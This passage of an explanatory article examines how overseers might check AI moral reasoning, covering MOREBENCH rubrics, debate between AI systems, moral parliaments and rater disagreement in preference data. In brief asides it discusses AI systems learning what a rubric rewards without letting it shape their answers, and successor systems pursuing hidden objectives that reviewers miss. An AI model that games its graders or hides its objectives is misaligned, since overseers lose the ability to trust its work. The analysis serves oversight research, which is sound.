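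UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes proposed tests in which researchers would write dilemmas that models cannot have seen before and then vary the details. For example, a competent model should find lying to one's spouse easier to excuse if the lie protects a surprise party, but its answer should not change with the day of the week. Some models have failed simpler tests, giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended.

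A health authority could run such tests without an answer key. It could check that the AI system's recommendation stays the same when the packages are renamed, and that raising B's total doesn't make the system less favourable to B. But the authority can't tell from such a test how high B's total should be before the system switches from A to B, because that depends on how much the worst off should count.

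### How a rubric produces a score

*MOREBENCH* has a rubric for each of its 1,000 dilemmas. In 59% of them the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to act for itself. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria, or about 23 per dilemma. The procedure runs as follows:

1. An expert reads the dilemma and writes at least 20 criteria, each of which a grader can answer with yes or no.
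2. The expert gives each criterion a weight from −3 (a critical fault) to +3 (critically important), leaving out zero.
3. Another expert edits the list and removes criteria that assume controversial moral claims.
4. A model responds to the dilemma.
5. An AI judge decides, one criterion at a time, whether the response meets it.

A response earns the points for a positive criterion by meeting it and for a negative one by avoiding it. The score is the points earned as a share of the points available:

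score = Σ cⱼ|wⱼ| / Σ |wⱼ|

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response earned the points and 0 if it did not. The table applies the rule to an invented rubric for the budget case, with 13 points available.

| Criterion | Weight | Brief case for A | Full case for A | Full case for B | Full case for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares total life-years | +3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
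| States how many go to the worst off | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains why the worst off might count for more | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Connects the recommendation to the reasons | +2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Recommends excluding disabled patients | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **62%** | **100%** | **100%** | **77%** |

The full case for D scores higher than the brief case for A, although D is the one package that the authority may not choose. This can happen whenever a score adds up merits and faults. In one of the benchmark's own rubrics, a team hoping to collect medical data on a Himalayan summit must decide whether to continue after one climber shows signs of altitude sickness. An answer that recommends leaving that climber behind with a colleague loses 3 of 51 points, so it could still score 94% if it met every other criterion. An authority that wants to screen recommendations should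 therefore reject those with the gravest faults, whatever their total score.

To test the AI judge, the researchers had two human experts grade 300 responses to 100 of the dilemmas, with each expert making 7,176 separate judgments. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then treated one expert's grades as correct and scored the AI judge and the other expert against them using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed. The AI judge scored 77 out of 100 and the other expert 75. The second expert's score is hard to reconcile with the kappa, because a kappa of 0.75 on yes-or-no questions normally corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 88. The experts may therefore have agreed less than the kappa suggests. But the AI judge matched the first expert about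 as well as the second expert did, and grading all 300 responses with it cost $1.91.

This supports using AI to decide whether a response meets a criterion, but it doesn't establish whether an AI judge can be trusted on the moral question itself.

### Good arguments for opposite conclusions

The test most relevant to an overseer used 30 of the benchmark's dilemmas. Six experts each received a randomly assigned conclusion for a dilemma and wrote three arguments for it, one each of low, medium and high quality, about 500 words apiece. Five other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusion. The AI judge then graded all the arguments.

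Scores differed significantly between low-, medium- and high-quality arguments. High-quality arguments for one set of conclusions averaged 0.53, and those for the opposite set averaged 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The low-quality arguments were easy to catch because the instructions for writing them asked for the reasoning of an average middle-school pupil who ignores important considerations, and the largest group of rubric criteria checks whether an answer identifies such considerations. The experiment doesn't show whether a rubric would catch a subtler fault, such as one false assumption underlying a thorough argument.

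The comparison of opposite conclusions could also miss rubrics that favour one side. Because the researchers assigned conclusions at random, each group of experts would have argued the favoured side about half the time, so the two groups' average scores would have been close even if every rubric strongly favoured one side of its dilemma. A better test would measure the gap between the two arguments' scores within each dilemma.

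Other evidence suggests that most of the rubrics are fairly neutral. Experts were instructed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whichever side they took. In the Himalayan case, an answer earns points for stating clearly whether to continue or turn back, and loses points for claiming that either choice is universally correct. However, experts could also write criteria that require a definite answer, mainly for dilemmas in which the AI has to act or all reasonable arguments support the same conclusion.

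A neutral rubric can help with screening. If the AI system argues for A without mentioning the worst off, a low score gives the authority a reason to look again. But a high score can't show that A is the better choice, because an equally careful case for B would score about the same. Adding a criterion that rewards choosing A would make the score favour A, but only because the people who wrote the rubric had already decided that A was better.

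In another of the benchmark's experiments, the researchers replaced three models' own reasoning with the experts' high-quality arguments. The models changed their choice of action in 81% to 92% of cases when the argument opposed it, compared with 1% to 10% when the argument supported it. This is evidence that a model's written reasoning affects its verdict, a question that none of the papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues had investigated. But a model that acts on whichever good argument it has just read could reason well and still have reached the opposite verdict from a different starting point.

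### Were the rubrics too specific?

On the benchmark, final answers from 2025 models met 85% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 65% of those about how the moral considerations fit together. Scores were only weakly related to ability in mathematics or coding.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these results underestimate the models. A good answer to a dilemma usually follows one line of argument and leaves out considerations that don't affect it, whereas the human experts' task was to list everything a grader might look for. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics too. An AI judge checked how many of the points in the human rubrics also appeared in the models' rubrics, taking the weights into account. The table compares this overlap with the scores of the same models' open-ended answers to the same 100 dilemmas.

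| Model | Size | Share of human rubric captured | Score of open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Large | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Large | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Small | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Small | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Large | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Small | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | Small | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The large models clearly included most of the considerations the experts listed. It is less clear that they are good at moral reasoning, because the small models included nearly as many. LLaMA 3.1 8B captured more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its open-ended answers scored 18 points lower. If listing considerations were a good measure of how well models weigh them, the two columns should rank the models in roughly the same order.

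Zhu and Lazar take the small models' results as evidence that these models also have the moral knowledge. They accept that writing a rubric and giving a coherent answer are different tasks, and that current rubrics can't test whether a recommendation follows logically from the argument for it. The results may instead reflect that a long list of general points, such as effects on other people or the need for more information, will match much of any rubric. One could test this by giving the AI judge a rubric that a model wrote for a different dilemma and seeing how much it still matches.

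The models' rubrics also included points that the experts had missed. Zhu and Lazar compared rubrics from 11 models with human ones on 100 dilemmas, chosen because the human rubrics had an unusually large number of points of their own. Across all the comparisons, they counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the human one. Much of the difference came from points about presentation and practical advice. The counts for consequences, harms and benefits were almost equal, at 878 for the models and 917 for the experts. In a dilemma about whether a journalist should write about a band whose singer faces misconduct allegations, only the human rubric included the point that another journalist might write the article anyway. GPT-5.4's rubric instead included consulting an editor, which seems less likely to change the decision.

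Zhu and Lazar also tried to explain why the open-ended answers scored so low. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against the benchmark's own rule that criteria should fit most good answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the suggested changes. The two models rewrote 44% of the criteria. The average score then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, almost entirely because of the rewritten criteria.

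One original criterion required an answer to describe the bad precedent a patient would set by habitually ignoring a therapist's advice. The new version requires the answer to address the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating. The new criterion is fairer to a good answer that never mentions precedent, but it is also easier to satisfy.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the models scored, which is grounds for some suspicion, but they don't seem to have favoured themselves. Their scores rose by 19.6 and 17.3 points, while gains across all 13 models ranged from 16.8 to 20.8. The larger concern is that the new rubrics hardly distinguish between models. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 after the rewrite, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either small models are nearly as good as large ones at this kind of moral analysis, or the new criteria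 are too easy to show the difference. Regrading the experts' low-quality and high-quality arguments with the rewritten rubrics would help decide between these explanations.

Both the original benchmark and the reanalysis start from dilemmas that have already been summarised. Snoswell and colleagues object that the summary does 99% of the work for the model by pointing out what matters. An AI system advising a health authority, by contrast, might have to find the one sentence in a 300-page file saying that a clinic has no wheelchair access. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) also criticises existing tests of moral competence, although Zhu and Lazar note that the models they tested did at least as well as people under favourable conditions.

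### Where the effort goes

Grading an answer with a rubric costs less than a cent, but someone first has to think through the dilemma, decide which considerations matter and give them weights. They do this work once, and the rubric can then be used many times. If writing and reviewing a rubric took four hours, deliberating on one answer from scratch took one hour, and using an AI judge took almost no human time, the rubric would save time from the fifth answer onwards. The original study used each public rubric at least 28 times, grading both the reasoning and the final answers of 14 models.

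A health authority that receives one recommendation about one budget would lose three hours by writing a rubric. It would save time if it graded 50 of the AI system's recommendations or used the same rubric every year. But a rubric that fits every year's budget has to be more general, and the rewritten criteria suggest that general rubrics may pass almost every recommendation.

By the definitions used earlier, a rubric is a second opinion written in advance. Its advantage over an ordinary second opinion is that a fluent case for A cannot influence an author who has not yet read it. A rubric also lets a weaker judge do the grading, since checking whether an answer mentions the worst off takes less skill than knowing that it should. But the quality of the grading still depends on how well the author understood the dilemma. If the AI system understands the budget better than the author does,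 the rubric may give no credit for the system's best points.

The authority would have to deliberate again, at least in part, in several situations:

- **The facts change.** If a new drug trial halves the benefit of A, a criterion that rewards citing the old figure will penalise a well-informed answer.
- **The rubric serves people with different values.** More than 70% of the benchmark's experts came from the United States or Britain. Another country's patients might add criteria about duties to family or change the weights.
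- **An answer raises something new.** If the AI system proposes repairing damp housing instead of buying drugs, the author may have written no criterion that covers it.
- **The AI system learns what the rubric rewards.** It may then mention every consideration on the list without letting any of them affect its recommendation.

The benchmark's designers kept half the dilemmas private so that models could not learn the rubrics for those dilemmas in advance. This protects the test, but it doesn't help an authority that wants to use a rubric to improve its AI system.

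### Training models on rubrics

Rubrics matter for training as well as testing, because reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's answers. *MOREBENCH* cites earlier work that uses rubrics to provide training rewards in fields where nobody can verify the outcome. For moral reasoning, Snoswell and colleagues propose collecting examples of good reasoning under a range of moral theories, training a verifier to recognise it, and using the verifier to train other models. In January 2026 the data company Scale AI, which helped build *MOREBENCH*, still listed training on its rubrics as future research.

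Test results suggest that rubrics can favor longer answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion. Training on rubric scores could therefore reward length. Among the 14 models in the original study, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the shortest final answers, averaging 2,069 characters, and had the lowest score, 63.4. Qwen3-235B averaged 5,995 characters and had the highest score, 77.6. The researchers also reported a length-corrected score, which is the original score per 1,000 characters of average answer length. On that measure, Claude Sonnet 4 came first and Qwen3-235B came ninth. Choosing between the two rankings requires a judgment about how much brevity matters, which can't be derived from the dilemmas.

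Training an AI system on a neutral rubric would also give it no feedback on which option it recommends. In the budget example, the full cases for packages A and B both score 100%, so training would teach the system to argue thoroughly but probably wouldn't change which package it tends to recommend.

The original study offers some support for this. It compared how the 14 models ranked 16 values, such as justice and care, with how well they scored, and found no statistically significant correlation, though 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Still, these results give an authority no basis for inferring from a high score how much importance a model gives to the worst off.

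An authority could instead state the moral view it wants the AI system to apply. The benchmark's experts wrote rubrics for 150 further examples, and each rubric follows one of five moral theories. Models' final answers averaged 76% when the models had to reason as utilitarians and 73% when they had to follow T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which compares the strongest objections that individuals could raise and does not add up benefits across people. A utilitarian rubric would favour A if life-years are a good measure of welfare, while a contractualist one might favour B because of what A would cost some of the worst-off patients. The authority would have to choose the theory, but the matching rubric could then help it check whether the system had applied that theory.

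## Debate and AI assistance for judges of contested questions

Graders using a rubric give credit only for considerations that its author thought of. In a debate, a second AI system searches for faults instead, and it wins by finding them.

### How debate helps a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems with the following game:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
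2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's win is the other's loss, so each learns to expose the other's errors.

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a system does best by telling the truth, and the judge can rely on answers they could not have found alone. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

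The debaters save the judge work by narrowing the dispute. Suppose one system claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, which is two too many. It must also give a separate count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, so the opponent picks a wrong half and the first system has to split that count in the same way. After about 20 splits, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check that the counts add up at each step and whether that last number is prime, which is far less work than counting the primes.

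With perfect debaters, this kind of narrowing would let a judge decide any problem in a class called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger than the class whose answers the judge could check alone. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, since human judges are fallible. The narrowing also works only if the judge can answer the last question correctly.

### A budget debate traced to its last step

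Suppose one system defends option A in the budget case and another defends B. They might argue about the following points in turn.

| Point in dispute | How the judge can settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether A's life-years add up to 1,000 | Redo the sum |
| Whether the trial behind A's main drug is reliable | Compare it with later trials |
| Whether the worst-off patients have another treatment | Look up what is available |
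| Whether last year's budget gave the worst off extra weight | Read the minutes |
| How much a life-year for the worst off should count | Choose a weight |

Compared with B, A gives the worst off 300 fewer life-years and everyone else 500 more. The two options tie if a life-year for the worst off counts 500/300, or about 1.67, times as much as anyone else's. B is better if it counts for more, and A if it counts for less.

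Splitting this last dispute into smaller ones doesn't make it easier. Counting the primes in half a range takes less work than counting them in the whole range, but deciding whether 3 life-years for the worst off outweigh 5 for everyone else is as hard as deciding whether 300 outweigh 500. The debaters can offer more reasons, for example that the worst off have already had fewer healthy years, but the judge then has to decide how much that reason should count.

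If both systems are skilled and honest, they may agree on the facts and argue only about how much weight to give life-years. The system whose option fits the judge's own weighting will then win. Training on such verdicts would teach AI systems to predict how the judge weighs life-years, whether or not the judge weighs them well.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the choice then depends on how much the traveller likes warm weather, the traveller is the judge and knows the answer. But a health board can't decide how much other people's life-years should count by consulting its own tastes.

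### Why debate over values needs experiments on people

Whether debate works depends on how the judge reasons, which researchers can't learn by studying AI systems alone. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, therefore called for experiments in which people play the debaters as well as the judge. Irving and Askell thought human biases might show up only in realistic discussions of values, which AI systems at the time couldn't sustain.

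Irving and Askell compare debate to an amplifier. An honest debater can win by exposing a judge's bias if the judge is willing to correct it. But if the judge welcomes arguments that reinforce the bias, a debater can win by supplying them, and the verdicts may be worse than the judge would have reached unaided. Debate might therefore help judges above some threshold of ability and harm those below it, though they call this only an intuition.

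An experiment on values also needs a standard to compare the verdicts with. Irving and Askell's ideal is the answer people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and no uncorrected biases, but nobody can observe that answer. Researchers could instead compare people's verdicts after a short debate with their verdicts after several days of reflection, though a bias may survive that reflection.

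Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to persist even under ideal conditions. When an AI system recognises such a disagreement, they want it to choose an action that is reasonable on either view, or to leave the question for further human deliberation. They think inaction is usually a safe fallback, although not always the best choice. Inaction suits decisions that can wait, but not a budget that the authority has to spend.

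### Experiments on disputes of fact

Debate has helped people judge contested claims with known answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and the judge could question them. In others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. The table shows how often judges were right before and after each kind of session.

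| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate's advantage over a single adviser was statistically significant overall and for judges with mainstream beliefs, but not for sceptics. The single adviser was also a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that such comparisons show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time.

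People find it harder to improve on an adviser that gives its own best answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 192 people four questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants could question an older OpenAI model, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time.

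Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. Together with the overall score, this implies that they got the wrong answer on about 18% of the questions the model had originally answered correctly. In 40 of the 72 successes, they drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from the model's replies, or did both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer in its replies.

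Half the participants read arguments for both answers before they questioned the model. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73%, compared with 69% for the others), and their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right. In a second study, people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues link such results to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A reviewer who expects the AI system to be right may interpret everything else as support for its answer.

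The authority could reduce this bias by showing reviewers the cases for A and B without saying which option the system recommends. But it couldn't repeat the comparison with the model's 75%, because no one knows how often the system weighs life-years correctly.

### Experiments on disputes of value

If people disagree about a question because they weigh the considerations differently, a good judge should be able to say so. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested whether AI judges do this. They collected about 900 questions from ten datasets, each question having two defensible answers. The questions covered moral dilemmas, ambiguous causes, ambiguous language, unsolved scientific problems, personal tastes, public controversies and social norms. Where a dataset recorded how people had answered, they generally dropped questions on which more than 70% gave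 the same answer. One of the remaining dilemmas asks whether a patient should undergo a procedure that would leave them paraplegic but save four others from paraplegia.

They tested five models, all released by 2024, in three roles:

- **Answerer:** The model said whether it agreed, disagreed or found the question debatable.
- **Judge:** The model read a case of up to 100 words for each side, written by another copy of itself. It either compared the two cases, with a tie allowed, or scored each separately from 0 to 10.
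- **Debater:** Two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie.

The table shows how often each model was neutral on a set of 43 moral dilemmas. With separate scoring, a model counts as neutral when it gives both sides the same score.

| Model | Answering | Comparing two cases | Scoring cases separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
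| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40% | 3% | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 39% | 34% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 1% | 29% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 3% | 32% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 14% | 21% | 19% |

Every model was less neutral after a debate than when it answered directly. On a second set of 100 everyday moral conflicts, the same was true of four of the five models, but Llama 3.1 8B's neutrality rose from 45% to 59.5%. The neutrality of the direct answers also depended on the instructions. GPT-4o was neutral on 84% of the 43 dilemmas when the researchers offered it a neutral option and on 30% when they didn't.

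Radharapu and colleagues conclude that models that give neutral answers may not actually be neutral. The figures don't fully establish this, because a judge can think a question is debatable and still find one side's case better argued. A judge that always preferred the case it read first would also never declare a tie, even though it favoured neither side. The share of debates that ended in a tie depended mainly on the judging model and very little on the debating models. The researchers take this as a sign that judges stick to their own stance, but a judge could declare ties at a steady rate and still be persuaded about which side should win.

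If an AI judge picks A as the winner, the authority can't infer that the debate settled the question, because the same model might have rated the choice debatable if asked directly.

AI systems can also reach agreement for reasons unrelated to the merits. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) selected the 1,000 posts that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Pairs drawn from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed each post for up to four rounds, trying to agree on who was to blame.

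When both models gave their verdicts at the same time, they agreed in the first round on 53% to 66% of posts and never agreed on 9% to 17%. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of these debates, compared with 28% to 41% for the other two models. When the models took turns, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round if Claude spoke before GPT-4.1, but only about 40% did if GPT-4.1 spoke first.

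Models that came to agree on a verdict also came to cite more of the same values, such as honesty or personal autonomy. One model may have persuaded the other, or one may have merely adopted the other's reasons along with its verdict. The models are now old, but an authority can run the same test on current systems. If changing the order in which the systems speak changes their agreed recommendation from A to B, their agreement gives the authority no reason to prefer either one.

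Discussion can also push models in a particular moral direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models gave more utilitarian private ratings after a group discussion than after reflecting alone. Training may not help either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that models that learned moral argument by rewarding themselves became more decisive but also easier to sway.

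### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and shared errors

Debate may fall short even on questions that have a right answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and others, considers a plan to have AI agents research the safety of their successors. The agents would produce many studies and combine them into an estimate of the probability that the next system is pursuing a hidden objective.

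Some of this research is crisp, such as proving a theorem, but much of it is fuzzy, with no clear criteria for success and room for experts to disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

Splitting such a task into parts doesn't remove the need for judgment. One part of a safety assessment might be deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts may disagree about that too. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question to what extent this is true in safety research.

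Debate breaks a claim into deductive steps that are simple to recombine, but a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain findings, which may all be wrong for the same reason. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe are much weaker evidence if they all rely on the same mistaken theory. AI agents are especially likely to make the same mistakes because they share weights, training data and training methods. Training them to win human approval makes this problem worse, since the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.

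Shared errors matter just as much for the factual parts of a health budget. Suppose ten copies of an AI model review a clinic's file, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking that the clinic has no wheelchair access. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten overlook it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if the wording of 5% of files misleads every copy, all ten will overlook it at least 5% of the time.

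The argument applies less well to the moral tradeoff itself. Whether an AI system is pursuing a hidden objective is a factual question, so an assessment can get it wrong. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight methods on completed research or on questions that experts can answer and novices can't. No such test exists for the choice between A and B. If ten AI reviewers all prefer A because they learned similar values, they may not be making an error, but their agreement is little better evidence than one reviewer's opinion.

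### Parliaments of moral theories

One way to make AI reviewers less alike is to have each argue for a different moral theory. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, propose a panel of AI delegates, for example a utilitarian, a virtue ethicist and a deontologist, who judges acts by duties and rules. Each delegate proposes an answer. The other delegates then revise it in turn, trying to bring it closer to their own theory while keeping it acceptable to the rest. Finally, every delegate scores every revised answer from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest weighted total wins:

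S(A) = Σ wⱼ sⱼ(A)

Here sⱼ(A) is delegate j's score for answer A, and wⱼ is the weight of that delegate's vote, which is meant to reflect one's confidence in the delegate's theory. The invented scores below show how much the result depends on the weights.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian's score | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Deontologist's score | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Virtue ethicist's score | 0.5 | 0.6 |
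| **Total with equal votes** | **0.60** | **0.67** |
| **Total if the utilitarian has 60% of the vote and the others 20% each** | **0.72** | **0.64** |

B wins with equal votes, but A wins if the utilitarian has 60% of the vote. Ouwerx and colleagues say that designers can adjust the weights to the context, and that finding suitable weights will take more research. An individual could use their own confidence in each theory as the weights. A health authority would have to decide whose confidence counts, perhaps through a survey or an AI-mediated discussion among citizens. Adding the scores also means treating a utilitarian's 0.9 and a deontologist's 0.9 as equivalent.

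Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They gave three chatbots 40 examples of answers to moral questions, each with scores that people had chosen for the three theories, and asked them to score 20 more. The chatbots' errors were 35% to 72% smaller than when they gave a single score for all three theories. This is a weak test, because a single score can't match three different ones. The result shows that chatbots can roughly predict what people think a theory implies, but not that a parliament reaches good decisions.

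The paper also acknowledges that a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. An authority that consulted the parliament on one pair at a time might never reach a stable choice.

A parliament could still help carry out Wang's proposal for recognising hard choices, because the authority can check whether changing the weights changes the winner.

### What debate can bring to light

A debater can help the judge most by finding an option that nobody had listed. Suppose the system arguing against B proposes a fifth package that costs the same and yields 900 life-years, of which 400 go to the worst off. This dominates B, so the judge can reject B without choosing a weight. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added alternatives to 307 moral dilemmas and found that people and models consistently preferred compromises. AI-written alternatives generally received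 better ratings than human-written ones, but the better-structured alternatives tended to be less practical. The judge would therefore need to check that the fifth package could be delivered.

Debaters can also expose false premises and inconsistencies, and an authority can measure how often they succeed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) note in *FindTheFlaws* that most experiments check only whether judges reach the right verdict, although a judge can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. They assembled flawed answers in fields such as medicine and mathematics, with experts' notes on the flaws in each. An authority could plant errors in the case for A. It might change a trial result, delete the sentence about wheelchair access, or give the worst off extra weight in one paragraph and not in the next. It could then count how often a debate helps the judge find the planted error,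 a result that people can agree on even if they disagree about A and B.

No similar test works for the final verdict. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure how well a debate rewards honesty by comparing how strongly the judge believes a system arguing for the true answer with how strongly the judge believes one arguing for the false answer. If the judge believes the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.6, the measure is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Applied to A and B, the measure would show only which option the judge finds easier to believe in. Sudhir and colleagues warn that methods that do well on their benchmark may work only where the truth is known.

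A judge can give probabilities instead of naming a winner, as judges did in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The paper's rationale was that debate can be useful even when it can't verify an answer, provided that judges aren't confidently wrong. For a moral tradeoff, the judge could report which factual disputes the debate had settled and what the choice still depends on. In the budget case, the board would learn that A is better if a life-year for the worst off counts less than about 1.67 times as much as anyone else's, but it would still have to decide whether to weight those life-years below that threshold.

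## Disagreement among raters in preference data

The board could ask a large number of people how much a life-year for the worst off should count. AI developers already collect judgments on this scale by paying raters to compare pairs of answers. They then train models to write the kind of answer that raters prefer. But raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two such datasets and found that raters favoured opposite answers, with at least one rater expressing a strong preference, on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other.

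### Why raters disagree

Suppose 100 raters compare the arguments for A and B, and 60 choose A. The split could have four causes, each with its own test.

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater misreads 400 life-years as 40 | Ask the same rater again later |
| Ambiguous instructions | Some raters take "better" to mean better written | Clarify the instructions and ask again |
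| Different factual beliefs | Some raters doubt that A's main drug works | Show everyone the same evidence |
| Different values | Some raters count a life-year for the worst off three times | See what disagreement survives the other tests |

When raters split 60–40 between answers A and B, two picked at random disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Asking the same raters again helps show whether they are unsure or hold settled but opposite opinions. If every rater had a 60% chance of choosing A each time, about 48% would change their answer, whereas hardly any would if their opinions were settled. Researchers seldom run this test. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in an archive of language research reported it.

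In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had 404 people choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

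Carelessness can't explain all of this inconsistency. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check, and people who took longer to answer were less consistent. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their view on whether a patient's dependents should matter when they had to explain their reasoning. Developers who average a person's answers treat such changes as noise, whereas keeping only the latest answer assumes that the person's view has improved.

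Clarifying instructions and adding information solve different problems. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. They added context to items that individual raters were unsure about. When raters were confident but disagreed, a group discussed the item and wrote guidelines. Context reduced ambiguity by 21% for words and 26% for comments among the most ambiguous tenth of items. Guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for words and 11% for comments among the most disputed tenth. But adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2% and 4%, perhaps because people who understand an item better can also disagree about it more firmly.

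Clearer instructions can also hide a disagreement about values. If the authority told raters to count all life-years equally, nearly all of them would choose A, but only because the person who wrote the instruction had already decided how to weigh life-years. Harvey and colleagues list better instructions as a remedy both for ambiguity and for judgments that depend on personal values, but in the second case the instructions replace the raters' values with someone else's.

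### What training does with a 60–40 split

Developers usually turn raters' choices into a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 60% of raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Very different groups of raters can produce the same number.

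| Raters | Share choosing A | How often a rater asked twice changes answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans slightly towards A | 60% | 48% | 0.41 |
| 60% are firmly for A and 40% firmly for B | 60% | Almost never | 0.41 |

A model trained only to earn the highest reward would recommend A every time in both cases. Many developers also replace raters' individual answers with the majority answer before training. A then wins every comparison in the data, and a wider gap between the scores always fits better unless the developer penalises large scores.

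A reward model should score two answers closer together when raters split 60–40 than when they nearly all agree, but the difference can be slight. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on average scores from 1 to 5. It put answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on the better one, and 1.34 points apart when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

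### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe the general form of this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is unavailable to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They proved that, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the standard method of training a reward model ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

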